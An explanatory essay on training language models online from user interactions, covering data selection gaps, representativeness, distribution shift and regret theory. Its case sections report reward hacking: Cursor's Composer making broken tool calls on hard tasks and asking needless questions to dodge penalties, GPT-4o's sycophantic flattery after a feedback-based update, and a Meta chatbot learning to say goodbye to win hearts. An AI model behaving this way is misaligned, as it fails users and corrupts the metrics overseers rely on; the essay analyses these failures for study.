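# Representative data for online training: how gaps between training data and real use shape a model, and how to find them

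## Online training and what it means for its data to be representative

Online training repeatedly updates an AI model during its deployment, using data from its recent use. Most language models are instead trained before release, on text, human-written examples and simulated tasks. Their developers adjust each model's parameters (the internal numbers that determine its output) until it does well on this data. The parameters then stay fixed until the developer trains a new version. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) calls such a model a "static artifact", because it meets many kinds of tasks after release and learns nothing from them.

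Dong and colleagues instead propose a loop. The model works on tasks on the user's side, and records of that work go back to the developer's servers. There the model extracts written lessons from the records and is trained to answer without the lessons as it would have answered with them. The new version then goes back to the users, and its work produces the next batch of records. Dong and colleagues tried this on two text-based games, Frozen Lake and Sokoban, whose rules the models had to discover, and the models solved more puzzles after successive rounds. The test puzzles came from the same games as the training records, so the gains show the loop working where training data and later use match.

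Other methods learn from conversation. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes one that compares the model's original answer with the answer it would have given had it seen the user's next message, and trains the model towards the second answer. Online training is also in commercial use. Cursor, which makes a code editor, ships an improved coding model as often as every five hours, according to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Such short cycles keep the data on-policy, meaning that the version of the model being updated is also the version that produced the data. They also keep latency low, where latency is the number of decisions a model makes before its developer has retrained it on earlier ones.

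Dong and colleagues expect a virtuous cycle in which broader deployment brings a richer training signal. That follows only if the training data include the broader range of situations. The deployment distribution is the set of situations the model meets in use and how often each occurs. The training distribution is the set of situations in the data that actually update the model and how much weight each gets. A region is a set of similar situations within either distribution, such as conversations about health.

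### An invented coding assistant

The assistant in this example and all its numbers are invented. Its traffic falls into three regions: routine code edits, database migrations (moving stored data into a new structure), and long runs that users leave unattended overnight. The data pipeline keeps a different fraction of each.

| Region | Share of traffic | Fraction kept | Share of training data |
|---|---|---|---|
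| Routine edits | 90% | 60% | 96.8% |
| Database migrations | 9% | 20% | 3.2% |
| Unattended overnight runs | 1% | 0% | 0% |

The last column follows from the two before it. If p(r) is region r's share of traffic and k(r) is the fraction of it kept, the region's share of the training data is p(r)k(r) divided by the sum of that product over all regions. Out of 10,000 sessions, 5,400 edits, 180 migrations and no overnight runs are kept, so migrations make up 180 out of 5,580, or 3.2%, of the training data. A distribution gap is a region that is absent from the training data or much rarer there than in deployment. The assistant has two such gaps, because migrations have about a third of the share they have in traffic and overnight runs are missing entirely.

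### Where an interaction can drop out

In one of those migrations, an engineer at a bank asks the assistant to move customer records into a new table, and the assistant writes the script and runs it.

The user's consent comes first. If the bank's contract forbids training on its code, the session never enters the data. If large databases belong mostly to large organisations, and these refuse more often than individuals do, refusals will remove a larger fraction of database migrations than of edits, even though nobody chose to exclude migrations.

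The next step is logging, and *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) represents a logged interaction as a task with its context, the model's response, and the user's next message. The bank's migration has all three if the engineer replies. An overnight run may lack the user's message, because nobody is at the keyboard when it finishes and the user may just read the output in the morning and close the window.

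Feedback can be a message, a click or an accepted edit. Many systems also count silence, so the developer must decide how long to wait for a response. In *Lecture 10. Data Distribution Shifts and Monitoring*, notes for a Stanford course, Huyen (2022) explains that a short window gives labels sooner but records some slow responses as no response. Twitter's advertising team found that most clicks on an ad come within five minutes, but some come hours later. For card fraud, customers typically have one to three months to dispute a payment. Feedback on a faulty migration can be similarly slow, because the damage may surface only when a monthly report comes out wrong, long after the pipeline has recorded the user as satisfied.

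The pipeline then converts the feedback into a reward, a number that scores the model's action and that the update trains the model to pursue. If the engineer wrote "Fine, but why did the site go down?", no single number would capture the message. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* notes that one user message can call for several changes that apply under different conditions, or can give no reliable basis for any lasting change. A cautious pipeline drops such records, and complicated work probably produces more of them. Dong and colleagues' method trains directly on textual feedback instead of a reward, which removes this step but none of the others.

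Filtering removes duplicates, corrupted records and sessions too long to process. A length limit alone could remove every overnight run. Weighting then adjusts how much each remaining record influences training. Importance weights can make up for a shortage by raising the influence of under-represented records, but they can't make up for kinds of use that have no records.

Each update combines the adjustments from all the records in a batch. In a batch of 1,000 from the invented assistant, about 32 would be migrations. When edits and migrations would adjust the model in opposite directions, the edits will usually outweigh the migrations.

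Selection is any step that decides which interactions enter the training data, whether or not anyone intended it as a choice. The fractions kept at each step multiply. If half the users consent, half of their sessions have usable feedback, and a filter passes 80% of those, only 20% of sessions enter the training data.

### The senses of "representative"

The statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller wrote four papers on the word "representative" in 1979 and 1980 and found nine meanings for it. One was simply praise for the data, which they paraphrased as "Take my word, without evidence, that my sample will not lead you astray" (quoted in Ochsner (2021), *Representativeness of Surveys and its Analysis*). In *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, Chasalow and Levy (2021) traced the word through a century of sampling and politics and advised people to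 use it sparingly, and rarely on its own.

Training data are representative in the strict sense when each region has the same share of the data as it has in deployment. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) calls this "reflection", and Kruskal and Mosteller described it as a miniature of the population. Coverage, a looser requirement, is the degree to which the training data include every region of the deployment distribution, in any proportion. If the assistant's pipeline kept a single overnight run, its data would cover all three regions but still be far from representative. "Representative" can also mean typical, as when someone picks out a hundred ordinary edits to show what users ask for. Such a collection may show the middle of the distribution very well yet contain no migrations.

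"Representative" can also mean good enough for a stated purpose. Ochsner argues that bias belongs to a particular estimate and not to a data set, so the same data can be biased for one question and sound for another. The assistant's 5,400 kept edits may be enough to improve its edits, provided they resemble the edits that dropped out, but they do not help anyone decide whether to leave it running overnight. Purpose matters especially in specialisation, which means training a model, or a copy of it, on one part of the deployment distribution. If a copy trains only on migrations, its data is very unrepresentative of the assistant's traffic as a whole but possibly very good for its own job.

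These aims can conflict. Chasalow and Levy note that a model may do worse on small groups because they are small, even when the sample contains them in the right proportion. In representative data for the invented assistant, overnight runs would make up 1%, which might be too few to learn from. A developer who collected extra overnight runs would improve the training but make the data less representative. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard looked at 108 papers that introduced new data sets in a 2021 conference track, and found that 66 appealed to coverage and 15 to the miniature; a paper could appeal to both. Ten simply asserted that their data were representative.

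*Indicators for the representativeness of survey response* (Schouten, Cobben and Bethlehem, 2009) defines the response to a survey as representative when everyone in the sample has the same probability of responding. A weaker version, which a statistician can test, requires only that the average probability be equal across the categories of a known variable. The definition carries over well to the pipeline if the fraction kept replaces the probability of responding. Under the weaker version, a pipeline that keeps 5% of the data from every region passes, while one that keeps 60%, 20% and 0% from different regions fails.

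Collecting more data does not correct a sample in which some cases are more likely to be included than others. In a Dutch survey of 1998 that Schouten and colleagues examined, a second month of interviewing raised the response rate from 47.2% to 59.7%. Official registers showed that 15.0% of the people in the sample had a parent born abroad. Among respondents the figure was 12.9% after one month and 12.5% after two, so the second month made the respondents slightly less representative on this measure. The best-known case is the 1936 election poll by the magazine *Literary Digest*, which received 2.4 million replies and forecast 57% for Alf Landon; Franklin Roosevelt won with 62%. The usual textbook explanation is that the mailing lists favoured the wealthy, though Zhao (2020), in *Sample representation in the social sciences*, mentions a rival explanation, that the people who replied differed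 from those who did not. With ten times the traffic, the invented assistant's data would include 54,000 edits and 1,800 migrations but still no overnight runs.

Schouten and colleagues also propose a summary figure, the R-indicator, which is one minus twice the standard deviation of the response probabilities. It equals 1 when everyone is equally likely to respond. For the invented assistant it is about 0.75. If the pipeline started keeping 60% of overnight runs, closing this gap, the figure would rise only to 0.77, because those runs are a small part of the traffic. A single number of this kind therefore changes very little when a small region is lost.

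All of this depends on how the regions are drawn. *Sampling in Software Engineering Research* (2020) points out that a sample can be representative on one parameter and not on another. For example, the assistant's data could match its traffic by type of task but miss an entire programming language. Finer divisions soon produce too many regions to manage. Ochsner repeats a 1977 calculation in which eight ordinary survey variables, including sex, family size and type of city, produce 57,600 combinations to fill. No finite division guarantees that the data match the traffic within each region. The migrations that survive the pipeline, for instance, may be the easy ones.

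### A change in the inputs and a change in the right answer

The table above compares shares at one moment, but deployment also changes over time. Huyen distinguishes two kinds of change, using X for the input to a model and Y for the correct output. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs P(X) changes while P(Y|X), the probability of each output given the input, stays the same. In concept drift, P(X) stays the same and P(Y|X) changes. In one of Huyen's examples of concept drift, a three-bedroom apartment in San Francisco was worth $2 million before COVID-19 and $1.5 million after many residents had left.

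If a new customer raises migrations from 9% to 20% of the hypothetical assistant's traffic, the inputs have changed but the correct way to do a migration is still the same. Selection can produce the same kind of mismatch without any change over time. Huyen describes breast cancer data from a screening clinic. Women over 40 are overrepresented because doctors encourage them to attend, but the risk at a given age is the same as elsewhere. In cases like these, the existing records remain correct, and the remedy is to add more records of the underrepresented kind.

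Suppose instead that a new release of the database software makes a once-safe command lock the whole table. Engineers send the same requests as before, but the right script is different, so training on any older record of a successful migration teaches the model the wrong script. The shares of each kind of request could match perfectly between the training data and real use, so comparing inputs would not reveal the problem. Frequent retraining helps only as fast as corrections get through the pipeline, and this pipeline discards four in five migrations.

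### Silent changes

Huyen observes that machine-learning systems "often fail silently". Users notice a crash, but a user who cannot read French will not notice a bad French translation. In online training, "silent" describes, more narrowly, a change in a model's behaviour during which all the metrics the developer monitors stay good, because those metrics come from the same selected data as the training.

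Setting some records aside for testing does not prevent this. Chasalow and Levy explain that held-out data represent the data set they came from, so a model can pass a test on them and still have learned a pattern that does not fit its deployment. Suppose an update to the invented assistant raises its success on edits from 90% to 91%, but lowers it on migrations from 80% to 60% and on overnight runs from 70% to 30%. An update can have such side effects because all three kinds of work depend on the same parameters. Average success rises from 89.7% to 90.0% on held-out records from the pipeline, but falls from 88.9% to 87.6% across all traffic.

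An audit sample would show the difference. It is a small random sample of all traffic, which graders assess in full whether or not the interactions would have entered training. Zhao distinguishes between trusting a sample because of how it was selected and trusting it because its composition is balanced. Only random selection protects against differences that nobody thought to check. Zhao also stresses that any one random sample is still subject to chance. A sample of 1,000 sessions would contain about ten overnight runs, so seven successes in one sample and three in the next could be luck. Consent may again be an obstacle, since a bank that refuses training may refuse grading too.

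An A/B test randomly assigns users or requests to two versions of a system and compares the results. It compares the old and new assistants fairly on whatever outcome the developer measures, but if that outcome is user feedback, overnight runs without feedback don't affect the results. A developer can also look for gaps between training data and real use with a critic model, which is used to find inputs that the training data miss or that the trained model handles badly. A critic could write a thousand overnight tasks in an afternoon, but the developer would have to check against real traffic whether they resemble the tasks users actually leave running.

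## Reports from deployed models trained on user traffic

Few developers have published accounts of training a model on its own users' behaviour. Cursor has described its method for two products, and OpenAI explained in 2025 why it withdrew an update to ChatGPT. SpaceX bought Cursor for $60 billion in 2026, according to The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor*. The editor became Grok Build at the end of November (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*), but the accounts below use the old name.

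### Cursor Tab

Cursor Tab predicts what a programmer will do next and suggests it, and the programmer accepts the suggestion by pressing Tab. The model runs whenever someone types a character or moves the cursor, more than 400 million times a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) explains how Cursor uses acceptances and rejections to train the model with reinforcement learning (RL). This method makes a model more likely to repeat actions that earned a high reward.

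Wrong suggestions are distracting, and sometimes nothing in the code reveals what the programmer wants, so the best action is to show nothing. GitHub Copilot, a rival product, used a separate filter for this. In 2022 Parth Thakkar found that it scored each suggestion on eleven features, including the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and hid those that scored below 15%. Cursor wanted Tab itself to hold back. In the simplified version that Jackson and colleagues give, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the probability that the user accepts, showing the suggestion earns on average

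0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

This is positive only when p is above 0.25, so a model that maximises this reward makes a suggestion only when it is at least 25% likely to be accepted. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance gets an average reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance gets -0.15. Cursor's real reward also accounts for the suggestion's size and for jumps to other places in the code.

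The update uses a policy gradient method. The model chooses its actions partly at random, and each recorded action changes the parameters in proportion to its reward, making the action more likely if the reward was positive and less likely if it was negative. The gradient estimate is unbiased only if the data are on-policy, meaning that they come from the version of the model being updated. After every update, Cursor therefore has to release the new version and gather fresh data, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

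When Tab withholds a suggestion, the user has nothing to accept or reject. The developer assigns this case a reward of 0, which carries no information about what the user would have done. In the simplest form of the method, an action with a reward of 0 doesn't change the parameters. Suppose that users accept only 15% of Tab's suggestions in some little-used programming language. The rejections teach the model to stop making suggestions in that language, which then almost disappears from the data that update the model. Training has then created a distribution gap that was not in the original data. If the model later became good enough for users to accept 40%, few users would see a suggestion, so little data would reflect the improvement. The random element helps only while the model still makes an occasional suggestion in that language.

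The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes and the two models had the same opportunities to make suggestions, the number accepted barely changed, because 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. For example, if the old model made 1,000 suggestions and users accepted 300, the new model would make 790 and users would accept about 303, so rejections would fall from 700 to 487. Programmers would be interrupted less often, but most of the gain could have come from the model learning when not to make a suggestion, with little improvement in the suggestions it made. The accept rate counts only suggestions that users saw, so it would also rise if Tab stopped making suggestions in a difficult language. Jackson and colleagues do not break the result down by language or type of edit, or explain how they compared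 the two models.

### Cursor Composer

Composer is Cursor's coding agent, which reads files, runs commands and edits code in response to a user's request. Most of its training happens in simulation. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) describes simulated sessions that closely imitate real ones, on a mix of tasks chosen to reflect the most common uses. Such a mix is likely to contain few examples of rare uses. Simulation also lacks a real user. In their March 2026 post, Jackson and colleagues write that the computer is much easier to simulate than the person directing it, which is their main reason for adding what they call real-time RL.

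Each five-hour cycle begins with billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from users' interactions with the current version. Cursor converts the users' responses into rewards, adjusts the parameters, runs a set of tests, and releases the new version if nothing has become significantly worse. The rewards are noisy, so each update needs a large batch. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplies some of the infrastructure, says live training is harder than training in simulation partly because a real request produces only one attempt. In simulation, a model can try the same task 16 or 128 times, and the developer can compare the attempts, which makes it easier to tell bad work from a hard task.

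The tests before each release also have coverage gaps. The main test, CursorBench, consists of tasks from the sessions of Cursor's engineers. AI Engineer's *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026), an account of a talk by Cursor's Lee Robinson, adds that most tasks come from the company's own code, which Cursor keeps out of training. The tasks are realistic, and a model can't have memorised the answers. But people who build a code editor probably don't move many bank records, so an update that made the model worse at that kind of work might pass.

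Cursor also ran an A/B test on Composer 1.5. The rate at which the agent's edits stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. These results are better evidence than the Tab figures because an A/B test has a control group. But Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes, margins of error or results by type of work, so an average gain of this size could hide a loss in rarer kinds of work.

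### Broken tool calls

Composer acts through tool calls, which are formatted requests to read a file or run a command. A call with the wrong format does nothing. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls from the training data, so Composer received no negative reward for them. It learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. This is reward hacking, which means obtaining reward or avoiding a penalty in a way the developer did not intend.

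An example with invented rewards shows why training encouraged the behaviour. If a success earns +1, a failure earns −1, and a genuine attempt succeeds with probability p, the attempt earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average. A broken call is discarded and earns 0, so it is the better choice whenever p is below one half.

| Chance of success | Genuine attempt | Broken call, discarded | Broken call, counted as a failure |
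|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | +0.8 | 0 | −1 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 30% | −0.4 | 0 | −1 |
| 10% | −0.8 | 0 | −1 |

A model can learn a behaviour that never appears in its training data. Genuine attempts at a task with a 30% chance of success usually fail, so the updates make them less likely. The probabilities of all possible actions must add up to one, so some other action must become more likely. Broken calls are among the few alternatives that the updates never make less likely.

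The developer's figures would look better as this happened. Suppose 1,000 tasks arrive, 700 with a 90% chance of success and 300 with a 30% chance. If the model attempts them all, it succeeds on 630 of the easier tasks and 90 of the harder ones, or 72% overall. If it breaks its calls on the 300 harder tasks, the data contain only the other 700, and the recorded success rate rises to 90% even though users get 630 completed tasks instead of 720.

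The problem can also spread to easier tasks. Many training methods subtract the average reward from each reward, so only better-than-average results make an action more likely. When the model attempts all 1,000 tasks, the average is 0.44, and genuine attempts become less likely on any task where 2p − 1 is below 0.44, or p is below 72%. Once the 300 harder tasks have dropped out, the average is 0.8 and the threshold rises to 90%. If the remaining tasks vary a little in difficulty, the harder ones now fall below the threshold too.

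To remedy this, Cursor kept the broken calls as negative examples. With the invented rewards, a broken call then earns −1, while a genuine attempt with any chance of success earns more than that on average, so the model has no incentive to make a broken call on a task it might solve.

The same thing can happen wherever failures can be left out of the data. Some developers exclude attempts that exceed the maximum length. The Cursor Research Team cites a study by Du and colleagues in which outputs then grew too long too quickly, as one would expect if exceeding the limit carries no penalty. The team tried excluding long attempts in small-scale simulated training, saw no benefit, and kept them in.

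Honest mistakes with tools remained a problem. Robinson's mid-2026 talk gives the example of a call that fails although the model had all the information it needed. At the point of the error, Cursor reminds a copy of the model which tools are available, and trains the original towards the copy's choices. This correction doesn't require a user complaint.

### Questions in place of edits

In Cursor's second failure, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because part of its reward came from the edits it made and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. If a question earns 0, then by the earlier arithmetic, asking has a higher expected reward than editing whenever the edit has less than an even chance of success.

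Cursor could not simply count questions as failures, because a good assistant asks when a request is ambiguous. One possible repair is to subtract a small penalty for each question and give the model credit for the edit that follows. If the penalty is 0.2 and the answer would raise the chance of success from p to q, asking has an expected reward of 2q − 1 − 0.2, and editing at once has an expected reward of 2p − 1. Asking then has the higher expected reward only if the answer raises the chance of success by more than ten percentage points. Under the faulty reward, asking was favoured even if the answer was useless. Jackson and colleagues say they changed the reward and editing stabilised, but they have not published the new formula.

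They noticed the problem because the share of responses containing edits fell steeply. That measure can reveal a change that affects much of the traffic, but if the invented assistant stopped editing only in overnight runs, the overall editing rate would hardly change. Needless questions also do the most harm in overnight runs, since nobody will answer until morning.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

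GPT-4o was the model behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI made five major updates to it in about a year, far fewer than Cursor makes to Composer, so this was not online training on a cycle of hours. But the April update did use a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a model update that led to sycophancy, the tendency of a model to please its user at the expense of honesty or good advice. According to OpenAI, the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened the primary reward, which had limited sycophancy, and that user feedback probably made the problem worse because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

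Before release, the new model generally did well in offline evaluations (tests on fixed sets of prompts), and users in a small A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. It trusted the users' response over the testers' doubts, and later said this was "the wrong call".

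The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The thumbs ratings were also part of the new reward, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well in the test for the same reason it did well in training. OpenAI acknowledges that its A/B tests lacked the right signals to detect sycophancy. It has said it will add sycophancy evaluations and let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics look good.

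Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, suggests that OpenAI trained a second model to predict thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this proved too easy to exploit. He argues that reinforcement learning with several rewards always optimizes the simplest one. He also asks who clicks thumbs-up. A thumbs-down usually comes from frustration, but he suspects that a thumbs-up often goes to an answer that is merely engaging. He observes that AI researchers habitually trust measurements over gut feeling, so when they decide whether to release a model, a large set of good scores can easily look like a complete evaluation.

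Lambert also wonders whether the new version might have been a far better assistant for most interactions and bad only for personal reflection and debate. If so, an average over all users would have favoured it. OpenAI's account gives this some support. People were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, but the company had not made this use a primary focus. Use had shifted towards conversations where agreeable answers can do real damage, and OpenAI had not updated its tests to reflect the shift.

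Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the harm came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and added newer data, and OpenAI says only that each change may have contributed. To separate their effects, OpenAI would have had to train versions that differed in a single change and compare how sycophantic they were.

### Do users expose reward hacking?

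Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a greater risk when a model trains on live traffic, but argue that it is also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in simulation just gets a higher score, but real users want their work done, so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report".

A user's complaint works as a bug report for training only if the interaction behind it reaches the training data. In Cursor's own first example, users met Composer's broken calls, and some were presumably annoyed, but the pipeline discarded those examples. The users' reactions could not correct the model until Cursor changed the rule.

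Some users never produce any interactions to train on. In the Sequoia interview, Federico Cassano, who led research on Composer 2, points out that people don't use a bad model and so give it no feedback. Cursor therefore trains Composer in simulation until it is good enough to release. Cassano is talking about the model as a whole, but the same could happen with one kind of task. For example, an engineer whose first two migrations go wrong may keep using the assistant for edits but do later migrations by hand.

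Even when an interaction reaches the data, user feedback can discourage a hack only if the user dislikes it. An experiment at Meta found a hack that users may have liked. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot trained on "Love" reactions, the hearts that users of Meta AI can attach to messages. Only about 0.1% of messages receive one. The hearts cluster in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing, and people often leave them on a pleasant goodbye.

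The researchers trained a reward model, which scores responses, to predict which ones would receive a heart. They trained it on a million examples, after raising the share with hearts to 10%, about a hundred times its natural level. They then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight given to this score, and randomly assigned users to them. Each version received at least a million prompts.

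| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts | Responses containing "bye" | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% | – |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

The version with the highest weight received the most hearts, said goodbye most often and scored lowest for helpfulness. In one conversation the user typed gibberish and the model kept saying goodbye. The model learned this habit from training data in which messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart. This version would have ranked first on hearts alone, but Han and colleagues found the problem by reading responses and counting words.

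The model's tone also became more cheerful, so the experiment does not prove that the goodbyes themselves caused the extra hearts. The 28% increase is small in absolute terms, from about 100 hearts per 100,000 messages to 128. The researchers randomised users but calculated the margins of error as if every prompt were independent. Because some users leave many hearts, the true margins are probably wider, and the 9.7% result, which only just passed the usual test of significance, is less certain than it appears.

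The hearts also came from an unrepresentative part of the traffic. The largest gains were in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, close to the areas where people were already leaving hearts. The reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones. It also sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because people seldom like being refused. Filtering such examples out of its training data barely helped, so Han and colleagues relied on a separate safety reward to counter this.

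### Missing comparisons and unnoticed failures

The Cursor and OpenAI accounts cover only failures that somebody noticed. Composer's editing rate fell far enough to show on a chart, and GPT-4o's flattery was obvious within days. A failure confined to a small part of a model's use, or one that users like, might never appear in such an account, so the known cases can't be used to estimate how common these failures are. They do show that the failures happen in commercial products with experienced teams, and the accounts describe the mechanism well enough for another developer to look for it.

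The accounts also rarely isolate the effect of training on user traffic. For Tab, Jackson and colleagues compare a new model with an old one and describe no control group. The Composer test has a control group, but it cannot show whether the same effort put into simulated training would have worked as well. To learn what training on user traffic adds, a developer needs to run two versions at the same time, only one of which keeps learning from its users.

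*AIGQ* (2026), from a team at the Chinese shopping site Taobao, describes a language model that suggests searches on the site's homepage and learns from which suggestions people click. In a ten-day A/B test, the team turned on daily updates for one group, and that group's click-through rate rose. The team concludes that daily training on live feedback reduces the mismatch between training and deployment.

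That is reasonable evidence about clicks, but clicks were also the reward, so the test has the same weakness as OpenAI's. The team used broader measures in a separate thirty-day test of the whole system, in which orders rose by 10.3% and more users returned within a week. For the daily updates, the team reports only the click-through rate and one other display measure, which don't show whether the extra clicks led people to anything they wanted to buy.

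## What theory guarantees about online training

Theorists have studied when a learner that keeps updating on its own experience is guaranteed to do well eventually. Their results put an upper limit on the learner's average loss, even when the situations it meets keep changing, but the limit covers only situations that reach the training data.

### Training on the states a learner reaches

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, studied programs that learn to act by copying an expert. The usual method is to record the expert at work and train the program to choose the expert's action in each recorded state. But the program's actions determine which state comes next, so after one mistake it may reach a state the expert never entered. It has no recorded example to follow there, and may keep making mistakes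 until the end of the episode.

Suppose an episode has L steps and the program makes a mistake with probability ε at each step in the states the expert visits. The first mistake can happen at any of the L steps and can lead to mistakes on up to L steps, so the expected number of mistakes can be as high as εL². If ε is 0.1% and L is 100, that limit is 10 mistakes per episode. If the program had the same error rate in the states it reaches itself, the expected number would be εL, or 0.1.

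Ross and colleagues designed their algorithm, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), to achieve the lower figure. The program first learns from recordings of the expert. It then acts, and the expert labels every state the program reaches with the action the expert would have taken there. The developer adds these labels to all the earlier data, retrains the program, and repeats the process.

One test of DAgger used a racing game whose track floats in space. A program that learned only from a human's laps did not improve with more laps, because the laps were all very similar and did not show how to recover from mistakes. After 15 rounds of training with DAgger, the program no longer fell off the track. In Super Mario Bros., the expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so the program that copied it had no examples of being right against one and often got stuck there. With DAgger, the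 program learned to get free.

Linear growth is guaranteed only if the expert can label whatever states the program reaches and mistakes are recoverable. If u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost when the expert takes over immediately afterwards, the extra cost per episode is at most about uεL. When one error can ruin the whole episode, u can be as large as L, so the bound can grow with the square of L and the advantage disappears. Some policy (a rule for choosing actions) that the program can represent must also do well on all the collected data combined, and the training method must be "no-regret", a term explained below. Even then, the guarantee applies to the best version in the series, which may not be the last.

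Like DAgger, online training of a language model uses data from situations the model reaches. But users rarely supply the correct action, which DAgger gets from an expert. A programmer who rejects a suggestion from Cursor Tab does not show what the right suggestion would have been. Cursor's correction for failed tool calls is closer to DAgger, because a copy of the model supplies a better action where the error occurred.

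### Regret

A loss is a number that measures how bad a decision was. Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, defines regret as the learner's total loss minus the total loss of a comparator, usually the single choice that would have done best over all rounds. A learner is no-regret if its average regret per round shrinks to zero or below as the number of rounds grows.

Orabona introduces the idea with a guessing game. In each round, an adversary picks a number between 0 and 1, the learner guesses it, and the learner's loss is the squared difference. If the learner always guesses the average of the past numbers, its regret after T rounds is at most 4 + 4 ln T, whatever the numbers are. After a million rounds, that bound is about 59, or 0.00006 per round. The proof does not assume that the future resembles the past, so such results are attractive to anyone worried about distribution shift, a difference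 between the situations in training and those in later use.

A learner can have low regret and still have high loss. Suppose the number is 0 for the first 500,000 rounds and 1 for the next 500,000. The best fixed guess is 0.5, which loses 250,000 in total. The learner loses almost nothing in the first half and about 250,000 in the second, so its regret is close to zero. But during the second half its guess rises only slowly from 0 towards 0.5, while the right answer is 1. The invented coding assistant would face the same problem if a new database release made a once-safe command dangerous. A fixed comparator is a poor standard after such a change. Theorists also study comparators that change over time, but the guarantees weaken as the comparator changes more.

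### Christiano's low-stakes argument

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano applied this kind of result to AI alignment, which roughly means making a model act as its developers and users want, in *Low-Stakes Alignment* (2021). He calls a situation low-stakes if any small set of decisions matters little, so that people care only about average behaviour over periods much longer than retraining takes. The developer then doesn't need to anticipate every tricky input. When the situations change, the model may do badly for a while, but the developer retrains it on the new data, and its mistakes while adapting do little harm in total.

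Christiano formalizes this with a sequence of T decisions. He values each option by the expected utility if the AI takes it and then behaves as an aligned model would from that point on. The stake ρ (rho) is the largest possible difference in value between two options at any one decision, and the latency is k decisions. The goal is for total utility to fall short of what an aligned model would have achieved by at most a constant multiple of ρk√T.

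When options are valued this way, the total loss is the sum of the losses at each decision. Suppose aligned behaviour throughout would be worth 100. If the AI's first decision loses 2, the most that aligned behaviour can still achieve is 98. If the second loses 1, that falls to 97, for a total loss of 3. Lasting damage counts against the decision that caused it, so the loss from deleting a backup includes everything that people later lose because it is gone.

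The long history is now a sequence of separate losses, which regret theory can handle. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the loss on recent data. It achieves Christiano's bound if the loss function is convex (explained below) and the aligned comparator is fixed.

Dividing the bound by T gives a bound of ρk/√T on the average loss per decision. No decision can lose more than ρ, so this is informative only once T exceeds k². If k is 1,000, the bound is ρ after a million decisions and 0.1ρ after a hundred million.

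Treating each batch as one round gives a tighter bound. If the developer updates the model after every k decisions, there are T/k batches, with a loss of up to kρ in each, so the regret is of order kρ√(T/k) = ρ√(kT). Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy (2026), in *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization*, trace this rate to work from 2002. For a fixed delay, no method can guarantee a better rate for convex losses in general.

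| Decisions made, with k = 1,000 | Average loss, Christiano's bound | Average loss, tighter bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | ρ | 0.03ρ |
| 100 million | 0.1ρ | 0.003ρ |

### Objections to the premises

Latency is measured in decisions, so it can be large for a popular product even when updates take only hours. Cursor Tab runs more than 400 million times a day and takes at least an hour and a half to update, so its k is at least 25 million. Under Christiano's formula, the bound would take more than 4,000 years to become informative. Under the tighter formula, the average loss would fall to 0.1ρ in about six days. Christiano works through only the case where k is 1 and expects longer delays to make little difference to the argument. The tighter rate supports that expectation, as long as the other premises hold.

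The tighter rate also requires the developer to know, for each decision, how the loss would change if the parameters changed slightly. User feedback gives only the result of the one response the user saw. If only the loss of the chosen option is known, Ryabchenko and colleagues' bound gains a term that grows with T to the power ¾ and with the square root of the number of parameters. For a model with billions of parameters, that term would make the bound useless. This worst case is too pessimistic for language models, because the developer knows how the parameters set the probability of each response. However, a single reward still gives a noisy estimate of the best direction for an update.

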